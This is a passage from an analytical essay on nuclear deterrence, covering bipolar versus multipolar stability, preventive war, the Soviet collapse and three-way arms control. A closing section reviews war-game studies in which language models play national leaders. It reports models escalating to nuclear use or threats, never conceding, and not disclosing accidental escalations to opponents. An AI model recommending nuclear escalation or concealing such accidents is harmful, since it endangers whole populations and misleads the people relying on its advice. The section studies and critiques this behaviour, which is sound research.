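A proper test would compare stable nuclear pairs with unstable ones, rather than nuclear pairs with all other pairs. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) does this with a model and a new dataset on the stability of nuclear pairs. In the model, conventional war becomes much less likely if either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. This supports Snyder's logic, but it gives little reason to want unstable arsenals, because the same incentive makes any war that does start far more dangerous.

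### How much the other rivals add

The other rivalries are only partly independent of the Cold War. The Soviet Union was one side in the 1969 crisis, and Russia inherited its arsenal and much of its doctrine. Indian and Pakistani leaders had also watched the superpowers for decades before they tested their own weapons. Their crises are the most useful new evidence because, unlike the superpowers, the two countries share a disputed border and have past defeats to avenge. But these crises are repeated tests of one pair of countries, often with the same outside mediator.

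There have also been few crises to learn from. The Nautilus Institute lists six since 1998: Kargil and those of 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. If each had carried the same independent risk of nuclear use, six crises without it would rule out only a risk above 39 percent per crisis, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The real risk was presumably far lower. But even at 1 percent per crisis, a century of crises at this pace would carry a roughly 20 percent chance of nuclear use.

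## From two powers to one, and then to several

The United States and the Soviet Union each had one rival that mattered far more than any other. Most great powers in history have had several, and the United States now faces two large nuclear rivals, Russia and China. If the Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other partly because there were only two of them, we can learn less from their example about a contest among three or more.

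### Two powers or many

Kenneth Waltz thought two powers were safer than many because their typical mistakes do less harm. He argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that leaders who face several powers can misjudge which of them will fight. Germany's chancellor in 1914 and Hitler in the 1930s both hoped their opponents would fail to unite. With only two powers, neither can doubt who its opponent is or leave the response to somebody else. Truman could not dismiss the invasion of South Korea as a quarrel in a faraway country, as the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain had dismissed the crisis over Czechoslovakia in 1938.

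Two powers are more likely to overreact than several are. Waltz considered this the lesser evil because at worst it wastes money on weapons and leads to limited wars. But the Korean War, one of those limited wars, killed millions.

Waltz also thought that two dominant powers could control their allies better than several powers could. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war because losing its ally would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. When Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain. It could do this because both countries depended on American protection far more than the United States depended on them.

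Deutsch and Singer (1964) had argued the opposite in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They reasoned that when there are several powers, an enemy on one issue is often an ally on another, and each government has to divide its attention among more rivals. An arms race needs two governments that watch each other closely, so divided attention should slow it down.

The American political scientist John Mearsheimer pointed out in *Back to the Future* (Mearsheimer, 1990) that having more powers means having more pairs that might fight. Two powers form one pair, three powers form three pairs, and five form ten.

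Which effect is larger depends on how much a government's attention to a rival affects the chance of war. Suppose that two powers on their own have a 1 percent yearly chance of war, and that five powers would each give every rival a quarter of their attention. If the chance of war between any two falls in proportion to that attention, to 0.25 percent, the ten pairs have a combined risk of about 2.5 percent, and five powers are more dangerous than two. But a rivalry involves two governments, and if the chance falls in proportion to the attention of each, it is a sixteenth of 1 percent per pair. The total is then about 0.6 percent, and five powers are safer. In practice governments don't divide their attention equally, and France and Germany certainly didn't before 1914.

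Deutsch and Singer did not expect a world of many powers to last either, because strong states tend to absorb weak ones. Italy, for example, had 70 or 80 city states in 1300 and about ten in 1527. Deutsch and Singer hoped only that moving away from two hostile blocs would gain time. They also said in a note that their argument left out radical changes in weapons, which is a large exception in the nuclear age.

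In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman (1984) suggested that both sides could be right, because "bipolar" can mean either that two countries hold most of the power or that alliances form two tight blocs. In data for 1815 to 1965, major powers fought wars about as often whether or not two countries held most of the power. But three-quarters of those wars were large when power was spread out, and three-quarters were small when it was concentrated. Tighter blocs tended to precede more war in the twentieth century, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but less war in the nineteenth.

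Wayman's results support Waltz less than they seem to. Wayman counted the world as bipolar whenever the two strongest powers had over half of the major powers' combined strength, which was true about two-thirds of the time. Most of those years came before 1945, when Waltz thought the world was multipolar.

Another American political scientist, Dale Copeland, objected in 1996 that the belief in bipolar stability rested on a single case, the Cold War. Mearsheimer had already conceded that no study was conclusive, since Europe had never been bipolar before 1945. In the ancient examples, Athens fought Sparta and Rome fought Carthage. Copeland's own theory, outlined in Wikisum's old study notes, *Copeland*, attributes major wars to changes in relative power. A strong state that expects to decline has a reason to fight while it can still win. With only two powers, it has just one opponent to beat,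 so bipolarity may even make war more tempting.

If Copeland is right, the Cold War was most dangerous when the balance of power was shifting. It shifted sharply at the beginning, when the United States was about to lose its atomic monopoly, and at the end, when the Soviet Union still had its weapons but was losing most of its other strengths.

### The American monopoly and preventive war

A state launches a *preventive* attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a *pre-emptive* attack when it believes the rival is about to strike. From 1945 to 1949 the United States could have launched a preventive nuclear attack without fear of nuclear retaliation. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill both expressed the logic of doing so, according to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the US Defense Department's public archive. They reasoned that other countries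 should have stopped Hitler by force before he grew strong, and that the same seemed to apply to Stalin.

Some American officers agreed, as Gentile (2000) describes in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*. An official report on the bombing of Japan, written mainly by General Orvil Anderson, argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first is self-defence. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised the country to revise its "traditional attitudes" to aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent the board's report to Truman with the paragraphs containing this advice in brackets so that he would consider them carefully.

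Gentile calls all of this preventive war, but some of it was closer to pre-emption. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, for example, hinted in 1948 at a surprise attack with biological weapons if the Soviets seemed to be planning one. But in the same memo he also urged a preventive nuclear war.

The most public calls for war came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended. That August the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned the speech. Soon afterwards Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post as head of the Air War College. Time's *Background For War* (1950) summarised the case for attacking, which was that the American lead would never be greater and that the Soviet Union might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres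 of American industry.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives moral aversion to starting a war as the most important reason the United States did not attack. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Another reason was the American diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler.

Preventive war also faced practical obstacles. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. The Harmon Report, an official study in 1949, estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. It concluded that the attacks were unlikely to break the public's will and might even unite the Soviet people. Meanwhile the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC-68, a strategy paper written in 1950, rejected preventive war partly on these grounds and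 partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. It recommended a large military build-up instead. Paul Nitze oversaw the drafting, according to his biography *America's Cold Warrior*, and Truman approved the paper only after the Korean War had begun.

Suppose that a war now would kill 10 million people and a war later, against a nuclear-armed enemy, would kill 100 million. Fighting now would save lives on average if the later war were more than 10 percent likely. If a war now would instead kill 50 million, because the enemy could respond by occupying Western Europe, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. People who thought a later war almost certain would want to attack in either case. The later war did not come, so an attack in 1948 would have caused a catastrophe to prevent one that never happened, though nobody could have known this at the time.

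This restraint is encouraging, but the temptation to attack was weaker than "monopoly" suggests. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought preventive war had been a "live issue" only for a small but earnest minority. A government with a lasting monopoly, perhaps gained through AI, might expect to lose much less by attacking than the Americans expected to lose in 1948.

Leaders may also fear a shift in power that is not happening. In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. A new estimate in 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. If American leaders had attacked to prevent this "missile gap", they would have started a nuclear war because of a mistaken forecast.

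### The Soviet retreat

By the late 1980s the Soviet Union was the declining power. Mikhail Gorbachev, its leader from 1985, announced large troop cuts in 1988, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, and accepted a united Germany within NATO in 1990. Soviet troops killed protesters inside the Soviet Union, including more than a hundred people in Baku in January 1990, but Soviet leaders did not go to war with another great power to stop the decline.

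The economy gave Soviet leaders a reason to retreat. Growth had slowed since the 1970s, oil prices collapsed in 1986, and the military took a much larger share of national output than in the United States. But economic trouble doesn't determine how a government will respond. Growth was already slow when Leonid Brezhnev sent troops into Afghanistan in 1979, and North Korea continued its nuclear programme through a famine in the 1990s.

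In *The long peace, the end of the cold war, and the failure of realism*, Lebow (1994) argues that balance-of-power theories explained the Soviet retreat only after the fact. Lebow, who interviewed Gorbachev and several of his advisers, thinks that leaders feared the consequences of an anarchic world and set out to change how states dealt with each other. Waltz had written in 1988 that the Cold War would last as long as the bipolar structure did. Yet Gorbachev had largely made peace with the West by 1990, when the Soviet Union was still one of two superpowers. One weakness of Lebow's interviews is that politicians may remember their decisions as freer and wiser than they were.

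Several scholars, including Daniel Deudney, John Ikenberry and Kenneth Oye, argued that nuclear weapons made the Soviet Union more willing to give up Eastern Europe. Soviet leaders had valued the region as a buffer since Germany invaded through it in 1941. By the 1980s any invader would have risked nuclear retaliation, so the Soviet Union could give up the buffer without becoming much easier to conquer. Austria-Hungary had no such protection in 1914, when its leaders gambled on a war with Serbia partly to stop the empire's decline.

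The arsenal cannot fully explain the Soviet retreat either, because the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons in 1968, when its troops crushed a reform movement in Czechoslovakia. Nuclear weapons may have made retreat safer, but a leader still had to choose it. Gorbachev came to power after three elderly leaders had died within 28 months, and if one of them had lived longer, someone else would have made that choice.

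### Who would control the weapons?

When hard-liners tried to seize power in August 1991, they held Soviet president Gorbachev in a villa in Crimea and cut off his communications, including his link to the system for authorising a nuclear launch. For about three days he had no control over a stockpile of roughly 30,000 warheads.

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, four new countries had long-range nuclear weapons on their territory: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. A war between former Soviet republics could have become nuclear, and unpaid soldiers or scientists could have sold weapons or material. In December 1994 Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in Prague, much less than a simple bomb needs.

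Governments worked hard to contain these dangers. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev promised to withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, and by May 1992 Russia had collected those in the other republics. The US Congress paid for secure transport, storage and dismantling through a programme sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. In 1994 Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect the borders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had agreed to give up the weapons. The last warheads left Ukraine and Belarus in 1996.

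The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* lists the Soviet collapse among supposedly ominous threats that led to no nuclear detonation. This is true, but we cannot tell how much the outcome was due to efforts to secure the weapons and how much to the danger being small from the start.

Under the agreement, Ukraine also gave up a possible deterrent against Russia, which seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Mearsheimer had argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons for that reason. But Ukraine would first have had to take control of the weapons from Moscow, and Russia might have attacked to prevent that.

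### Did the rivalry fade, or did one side win?

An optimist can conclude that deterrence keeps rivals from fighting until their quarrel fades. A pessimist can reply that the rivalry ended with one winner, and that the loser happened to accept defeat peacefully. They disagree mainly about what a hard-liner in Gorbachev's place would have done. The optimist thinks there would have been more bloodshed in Eastern Europe but no war with the United States, while the pessimist thinks there would have been a real chance of such a war.

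One peaceful ending does little to settle this. Suppose the optimist gives a declining nuclear power a 95 percent chance of avoiding war with its main rival, and the pessimist gives it 50 percent. Someone who thought both views equally likely before 1989 should be only about 66 percent confident in the optimist's view afterwards.

The rivalry between the Soviet Union and China ended differently. Gorbachev visited Beijing in 1989, twenty years after the border clashes, to restore normal relations, and in 1991 the two countries agreed on most of their eastern border. A nuclear rivalry can therefore fade without either side defeating the other, although Soviet weakness probably made this settlement easier.

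The American victory was also less final than it looked in 1991. Russia kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the United States, and by 2022 its president was making nuclear threats over Ukraine. Before nuclear weapons, the winner of a great rivalry could often disarm the loser, as the Allies disarmed Germany in 1945. A nuclear power that loses its empire can keep its deterrent, which makes the rivalry more likely to end peacefully but also allows it to return.

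### A single superpower

In 1990, before anyone knew how the Cold War would end, Mearsheimer predicted that if both superpowers withdrew from Central Europe, Europe would have five major powers: Germany, France, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps Italy. He expected a markedly higher risk of major crises and war, though probably less violence than between 1900 and 1945. He recommended that Germany acquire a secure nuclear deterrent and that some American troops stay in Europe.

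American troops stayed, NATO expanded and Germany did not build nuclear weapons, so Europe never met the conditions of Mearsheimer's forecast. His warning that old feuds among the nationalities of Eastern Europe might return seemed right when Yugoslavia broke up in the 1990s. The war in Ukraine does not confirm the rest of the forecast, because it began while the United States was still committed to Europe's defence and so cannot have been caused by an American withdrawal. The major powers of Western Europe have not fought each other.

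Scholars also debated whether the world was safer with one superpower. The political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that it was, because the American lead was too large for any state to challenge, and other states had less reason to compete with each other while the United States dominated their regions. Nuno Monteiro, another political scientist, replied in 2011 that having a single superpower creates its own risk of war. Small states that resist it have no other great power to protect them, so they may arm themselves and end up fighting it. By then, the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War, including in Iraq, Kosovo and Afghanistan.

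Wohlforth and Monteiro mostly had different wars in mind. Both could explain why great powers did not fight each other after 1991, and the wars Monteiro counted were far smaller than a great-power war would have been. But nuclear deterrence could also explain that peace, since Russia and China could retaliate even when they were weakest.

Waltz (2000) still thought that competition among several powers was more complicated than competition between two, because each is less certain of the others' strength. He also expected other states to balance American power eventually. China's rise suggests he was right about this, although Wohlforth still argued in 2023 that the United States had no equal.

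### Three nuclear powers

In *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, the political scientist Dylan Motin counts China, Russia and the United States as today's great powers. To see how systems with three great powers behave, Motin examines the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and China in the third and sixth centuries AD. Over a total of 174 years, these systems had nine wars involving most of their great powers, or about one every 19 years. In earlier research, Motin found one such war every 39 years in systems with more than three great powers and every 35 years in systems with two.

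If three-power systems had the same underlying rate of war as larger ones, the chance of nine or more wars in 174 years would be about 4 percent. But Motin compares three ancient cases with modern Europe, and none of the ancient states had nuclear weapons. He also left out several three-power systems that lasted only a few years. His figures do not support Waltz either, since wars were slightly more frequent with two powers than with many.

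The second-strongest power started seven of the nine wars and the weakest started none. Motin thinks the weakest has the most to fear from the destruction of either of the others, since it would be left alone with a much stronger neighbour. In Motin's example, three states have 9, 6 and 3 units of power. If the weakest joins the strongest to defeat the middle one, it ends up with 5 units against 13. If it joins the middle one to defeat the strongest, it ends up with 6 against 12, which is still bad but better. Motin therefore expects Russia and China to stay together against the United States, despite their long common border.

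R. Harrison Wagner was more hopeful, arguing in 1986 that three roughly equal powers should be peaceful, because the third would be in danger if an attacker absorbed its victim and so would always defend the victim. This works only if help arrives in time, which a country under nuclear attack can't count on.

China kept only a small force for retaliation, so for a long time it could ignore the size of the superpowers' arsenals. The US Defense Department estimated in 2020 that China had just over 200 warheads. By 2024 it estimated more than 600 and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each but did not cover China.

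Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and each government has since blamed the other for the failure of arms control. In Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), a Russian envoy says Washington wanted to be free to expand its forces quickly. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the two governments reportedly had an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. But in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) saw little agreement on what should replace the treaty. In September the Kremlin's spokesman predicted long and meticulous negotiations, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

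Trump wants a nuclear arms treaty that includes China. The November meeting in Shenzhen was the first to bring together the American, Russian and Chinese leaders, as Dominican Republic Post's *Why is China resisting a nuclear treaty with the US and Russia?* (2026) noted beforehand. China has resisted, and Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) connects this to China's much smaller arsenal. Equal limits at the old level would let China more than double its forces, while a freeze would make it accept a permanently smaller arsenal. Naval powers faced a similar problem in 1922, when Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan came to resent its share and left the system in 1936.

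There is also a mathematical obstacle. Let A, B and C be the sizes of the three arsenals, and suppose that the first two countries each want to match both of their rivals combined:

A ≥ B + C and B ≥ A + C

Adding these gives A + B ≥ A + B + 2C, so C ≤ 0. Two countries can both meet this standard only if the third has no weapons. For example, if Russia has 1,550 warheads and China has 600, the United States needs 2,150. Russia then needs 2,750, which raises the American requirement to 3,350, and so on without limit.

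Deterrence does not require such a race, because it depends on how many weapons survive an attack. Waltz argued that once no state can disarm another, the relative size of their arsenals becomes irrelevant. Suppose that three countries have 400 missiles each, that each missile fired has an even chance of destroying one missile on land, and that retaliating against one country takes 100 missiles. If one country keeps all its missiles on land and both rivals fire everything at them, about 100 survive, enough to retaliate against only one rival. If it had instead put half of its missiles in submarines that nobody can find, those 200 would survive, enough to retaliate against both.

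A third power raises the number of weapons each country needs. Motin points out that a country may fear that using up its arsenal on one enemy would leave too little to deter the other. In the example, each country needs 200 surviving weapons instead of 100. But that number does not rise further when a rival builds more missiles, as long as the submarines stay hidden.

This reply will not satisfy a government that wants to destroy enemy weapons before they can be used. American planners have often wanted this ability to limit the damage if deterrence fails. For them, every missile that Russia or China adds is another target, and each American weapon aimed at one country may also worry the other.

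Three nervous governments can also frighten each other more than two can. In the earlier example of a gradual spiral, fear doubled each government's chance of attacking from 5 to 10 percent. With three governments, if each one's chance rises by half a point for every point in each rival's chance, that chance, x, must satisfy x = 5 + 0.5x + 0.5x. This has no solution, so the fear grows until somebody attacks. If Deutsch and Singer are right that governments divide their attention, each reaction might be only half as strong, and the three would also settle at 10 percent.

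A conflict between two of the powers could also alarm the third directly. American land-based missiles fired at China would probably fly over Russia, and Russian officers would have only minutes to work out where the missiles were going.

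## Simulated crises with people and with AI models

There have been too few crises between nuclear powers for reliable statistics, and researchers can't rerun one with a different president. They can instead simulate a crisis many times, changing one detail to see what difference it makes. American officials played out imaginary nuclear wars throughout the Cold War. More recently, researchers have had large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the national leader.

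### War games with people

In 1983 the Pentagon tested its war plans in a secret game called Proud Prophet. Schelling had suggested it and led the umpires. According to *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room, play began on 13 June and ran around the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people took part. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final American decisions through stand-ins to hide their involvement from the other players.

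The game opened with a biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet-led forces then invaded. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team replied in kind. Both sides then used larger weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Europe. Next came strategic strikes on military bases, which also damaged cities. The two sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Finally Weinberger ordered an all-out attack, the last step in NATO's doctrine. Half a billion people died in the game, although neither side had wanted a nuclear war.

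In the game, the Soviet side did not accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, though American planners had assumed it would. Nitze had warned of roughly this when he called Schelling's advice on Berlin a mug's game. But Americans played the Soviets, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, so the game cannot show what Moscow would have done. The official report is heavily redacted, and much of the public story comes from people who were there. One of them, Paul Bracken, wrote that Weinberger and Vessey afterwards rejected early nuclear use and *launch on warning*, which means firing missiles before an apparent attack has landed.

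In other Cold War games, senior officials held back from using nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) used declassified records to study why. Players wanted to avoid retaliation, but they also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Proud Prophet may have escalated further because it was meant to follow the existing plans and see where they led.

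Neither kind of game was an experiment, because nobody ran the same crisis with and without a particular weapon. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) came closer with a game about cyberattacks on nuclear forces, played by 580 people. It tested whether leaders who feared that hackers could disable their nuclear weapons would rush to use them first. That fear gave players no immediate reason to strike. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident in their own ability to hack the enemy, because they planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces.

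This study is large for a war game, but its 580 players made decisions in groups, so the sample is smaller than 580. Schneider told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that she usually divides players into groups of four to six, with roles such as head of state and finance minister. Groups of that size would give about 97 to 145 separate decisions.

### Surveys and automated threats

Survey experiments can reach far more people. Researchers describe a crisis, vary one detail at random, and compare the answers. In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported such an experiment about an imaginary war with Iran. A clear majority of Americans approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. This is hard to reconcile with a strong nuclear taboo among the public. However, Iran could not retaliate with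 nuclear weapons, so the result is weak evidence about mutual deterrence. The Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons*, which introduces a talk by Pauly, adds that the public does not make these decisions.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) surveyed British members of parliament and the British public to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. In an imaginary crisis with Russia, respondents tended to find a threat more credible if an automated system would carry it out. This fits Schelling's logic that a threat can gain force when the threatener does not fully control it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, finds the implications for crisis stability troubling. An automated threat is believable because no one can stop it, but that also removes the kind of human judgment Petrov used in 1983 when he decided that a satellite warning was false.

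A more credible threat can therefore raise the risk of war even if it deters some challenges. Suppose automation cuts the number of serious challenges from ten to five, but raises the chance that each one ends in nuclear war from 1 to 3 percent. The total risk of nuclear war then rises from about 10 percent to 14 percent. A survey can measure whether people believe the threat, but not how often the automated system would fail.

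### The first games with language models

Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later work. In one, Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. According to the summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), every model tended to escalate, often suddenly and unpredictably, and none calmed the situation over the course of a game. Nuclear attacks were rare.

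Lamparth and colleagues compared how OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations and 214 national security experts played the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many points, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with the details of the scenario. The models also took little account of who the other players were supposed to be. The game had no nuclear options. The study's major strength is its comparison with humans, which most later studies lack.

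All of these models are now obsolete, and even at the time their behaviour was easy to change. *Managing Escalation* repeated the game from Rivera's study with two simple, non-technical changes, which substantially reduced the escalation. The tendency to escalate therefore came partly from how the researchers had set up the game.

### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models and a much more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of explanation.

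Two invented countries, loosely based on the superpowers around 1960, confronted each other over territory, allies or survival. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and the weaker army, while Beta had 347 warheads and the stronger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention (the signal) and chose an action, which did not have to match it. Both sides acted at the same moment.

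The models chose from 30 actions. They saw a description of each action but not the number assigned to it, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A limited nuclear strike on a military target was assigned 450. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew the increase was unintended.

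| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use (450) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat (850) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out strategic war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the tactical level in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted all 40 turns and never went beyond talk of nuclear weapons. Strategic war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents turned less extreme choices into all-out attacks.

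No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took, in about 7 percent of choices, was to return to the positions held before the crisis. Payne counted 285 explicit warnings of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent stepped back on the next turn after only 27 percent of them.

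Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling the opponent about them, but none did, and opponents then treated the accidents as deliberate. The 1963 hotline was meant to solve a similar problem.

### What the rules rewarded

The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two hidden numbers, and a big enough lead ended the game. Conceding therefore meant losing territory and could not lead to a compromise, because the rules had no negotiated settlement. In a real crisis, a concession can bring one in return, as when Kennedy privately promised to remove the missiles from Turkey. Since conceding was usually a losing move in the game, it is less surprising that no model conceded anything.

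The scoring also favoured limited nuclear use. A strategic threat counted as only 350 until either side had reached the tactical level, and in full after that. Suppose one country threatens the other's cities (850) while its opponent fights an all-out conventional war (100). Before any nuclear use, the difference is 350 − 100 = 250. Afterwards it is 850 − 100 = 750, so the same threat gains three times as much territory.

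A more basic problem is that the rules did not guarantee retaliation. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a country that chose it alone could win before its victim could respond. Under mutual assured destruction, the victim's submarines would still fire. Payne's game therefore tests how models bargain and threaten, but it is a poor test of whether an enemy's second-strike capability would deter them.

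The scenario texts also encouraged escalation. In one, the model read that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction. In another, it read that backing down would make allies defect. A model that followed these instructions literally might escalate in the game without being inclined to recommend escalation elsewhere.

These prompts also complicate the finding about deadlines. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline but lost all three with one. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in only 17 percent of its games without deadlines but in every game with one, apparently because it had no later turns in which to recover. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, including the one about a first strike, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A fair test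 would run the same scenario with and without the deadline. Even so, the reversal is a good reason not to call a model cautious just because it behaved cautiously in one setting.

Payne also concluded that high mutual credibility can speed up conflict, which would challenge deterrence theory, since it usually treats credible threats as a source of restraint. The evidence is one game in which Claude played itself. Each side rated the other's threats as believable, and the game ended in seven turns. GPT-5.2 also rated its copy as credible, but that game ran to the maximum length. Gemini's copies distrusted each other and still finished in nine turns. Whether the models were credible seems to have mattered less than what they were credible about, since GPT-5.2 reliably signalled restraint and Claude reliably followed through on aggression.

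### Ninety-five percent of what?

Such experiments have produced alarming headlines, as Panda and Reddie (2026) note in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. The New York Post, for example, called AI models "bloodthirsty" and more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Payne's tournament had no human players, so it cannot support that comparison.

The 95 percent figure is the share of games, not of decisions. The two sides made about 650 choices. Payne lists 28 choices at or above the tactical level that were made before a game's final turn, and the final turns of the 21 games could add at most 42 more, so between 4 and 11 percent of choices reached that level. An average game had about 31 choices, and if each had a 7 percent chance of reaching the tactical level, at least one would do so in 89 percent of games. Some of the counted choices were strategic threats rather than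 nuclear use. The count includes these threats because they have higher hidden numbers than a limited strike.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) is a larger study that counts individual answers instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping others from building them. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt five times to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick from American companies, and DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3 from Chinese ones.

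In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the two nuclear options together made up 8 percent of ERNIE's answers and 23 percent of GLM's.

GPT-5.2 was tested in both 2026 studies, so at least for that model, a newer version cannot explain the difference in results. In Payne's game, models faced an opponent, could win territory and could try to reverse earlier defeats. The benchmark involved a single decision with none of these features. It is hard to say whether models have become more or less aggressive since 2024, because each study used a different game as well as different models.

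A low rate of nuclear recommendations per decision is also less reassuring in a long crisis. Gemini recommended nuclear use in 1.9 percent of its answers, the highest rate of any model in the benchmark, although it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. If a government faced 31 such decisions and followed the advice every time, the chance of at least one nuclear strike would be about 45 percent. This assumes that the decisions are independent and equally serious, which real ones would not be.

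The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. All five runs agreed for only 43 percent of escalation prompts, and for 24 percent the runs included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. In one scenario, Llama recommended a conventional threat four times and conventional force once. If those proportions held over many runs, two officers who asked it the same question would get different advice about a third of the time.

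The advice also changed with details that should matter less than the facts of a crisis. The average share of nuclear options was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. *Managing Escalation* describes an earlier study, not specifically about nuclear weapons, in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2.

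In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent had nine models play a country that could win the game immediately by launching nuclear weapons at an opponent that had none. Some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

The benchmark's fixed options leave out much of diplomacy, such as private messages and conditional offers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers, though reviewers could match most of the alternatives the models proposed to an option already on the list. Human experts did not answer the same questions, so nobody knows whether a threat rate of 20 percent is higher than theirs would be.

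### Advisers and leaders

The American defence analyst P. W. Singer thinks this research focuses on the wrong danger. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no leader will let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because elected politicians trust their own judgement too much and have too much to fear from voters, while authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share power. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He worries more that AI will intensify arms races, help leaders misjudge their rivals, and guide weapons that leave only a few minutes to respond.

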